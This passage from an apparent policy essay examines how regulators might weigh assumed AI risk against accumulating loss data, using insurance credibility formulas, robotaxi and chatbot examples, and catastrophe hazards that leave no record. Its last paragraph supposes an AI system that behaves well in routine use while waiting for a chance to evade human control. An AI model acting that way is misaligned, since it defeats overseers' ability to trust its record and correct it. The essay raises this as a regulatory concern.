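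Insurance supervisors have an advantage here because they can base their standard figures on the losses of many insurers. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, has consulted on recalibrating the standard figures for premiums and claims. The European Commission also amended the regulation in 2026 to specify figures that a new directive required. A robotaxi regulator could start with human drivers' crash rates and recalibrate as more companies reported, but a regulator concerned with AI-assisted biological attacks would have no industry average to start from.

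Public opinion might set the assumed risk too high. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* examined what people would pay to reduce possible hazards from traces of medicines in drinking water, the plastic chemical BPA and the weedkiller atrazine. Even people who were unsure whether a hazard put them at risk would pay substantial amounts. The study concludes that people overreact to novel threats, and that policies based on their immediate reactions could waste resources.

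Expert forecasters may also have a reason to give high estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster unsure between a low figure and a higher one therefore has a reason to choose the higher. Developers have the opposite incentive when a low figure would reduce their costs.

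The regulator could publish its reasons, let companies and critics challenge them, and set a date for reconsidering the number. That would make the number easier to correct, but it would still rest on judgement. The sliding scale reduces the influence of that judgement as evidence accumulates, which is a real improvement for robotaxis but a much smaller one for hazards that produce no evidence.

### Catastrophes missing from routine data

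Suppose a chatbot has handled a billion conversations, and its developer knows very accurately how often it gives customers wrong answers about refunds. Its record of refund errors should get a Z close to 1. If the regulator used the same Z for biological weapons risk, the cautious assumption would nearly disappear from the calculation, even though refund conversations provide almost no evidence about that risk.

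The regulator therefore needs a separate Z for each hazard. Insurance rules already partly separate hazards in this way. Insurers using the premium formula must remove catastrophe claims from their records to the extent that another part of the capital rules covers them. This prevents five calm years from making catastrophes look impossible, and one terrible year from distorting the estimate of ordinary losses.

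For a catastrophe with no relevant record, Z is 0 and the formula returns the regulator's assumption. Officials still have to distinguish hazards that the routine data can help estimate from those that they can't, so a version of the dividing line remains despite the sliding scale. This version is easier to defend than a threshold of 100 claims because it depends on the data's relevance as well as their quantity.

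Small losses can sometimes provide evidence about large ones. Astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to ones too large to have been observed. A regulator might do the same with AI-related power cuts if small and large ones had the same causes. But an AI system intent on evading human control might behave well in routine use until it had a chance to succeed, so a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence that it was safe.
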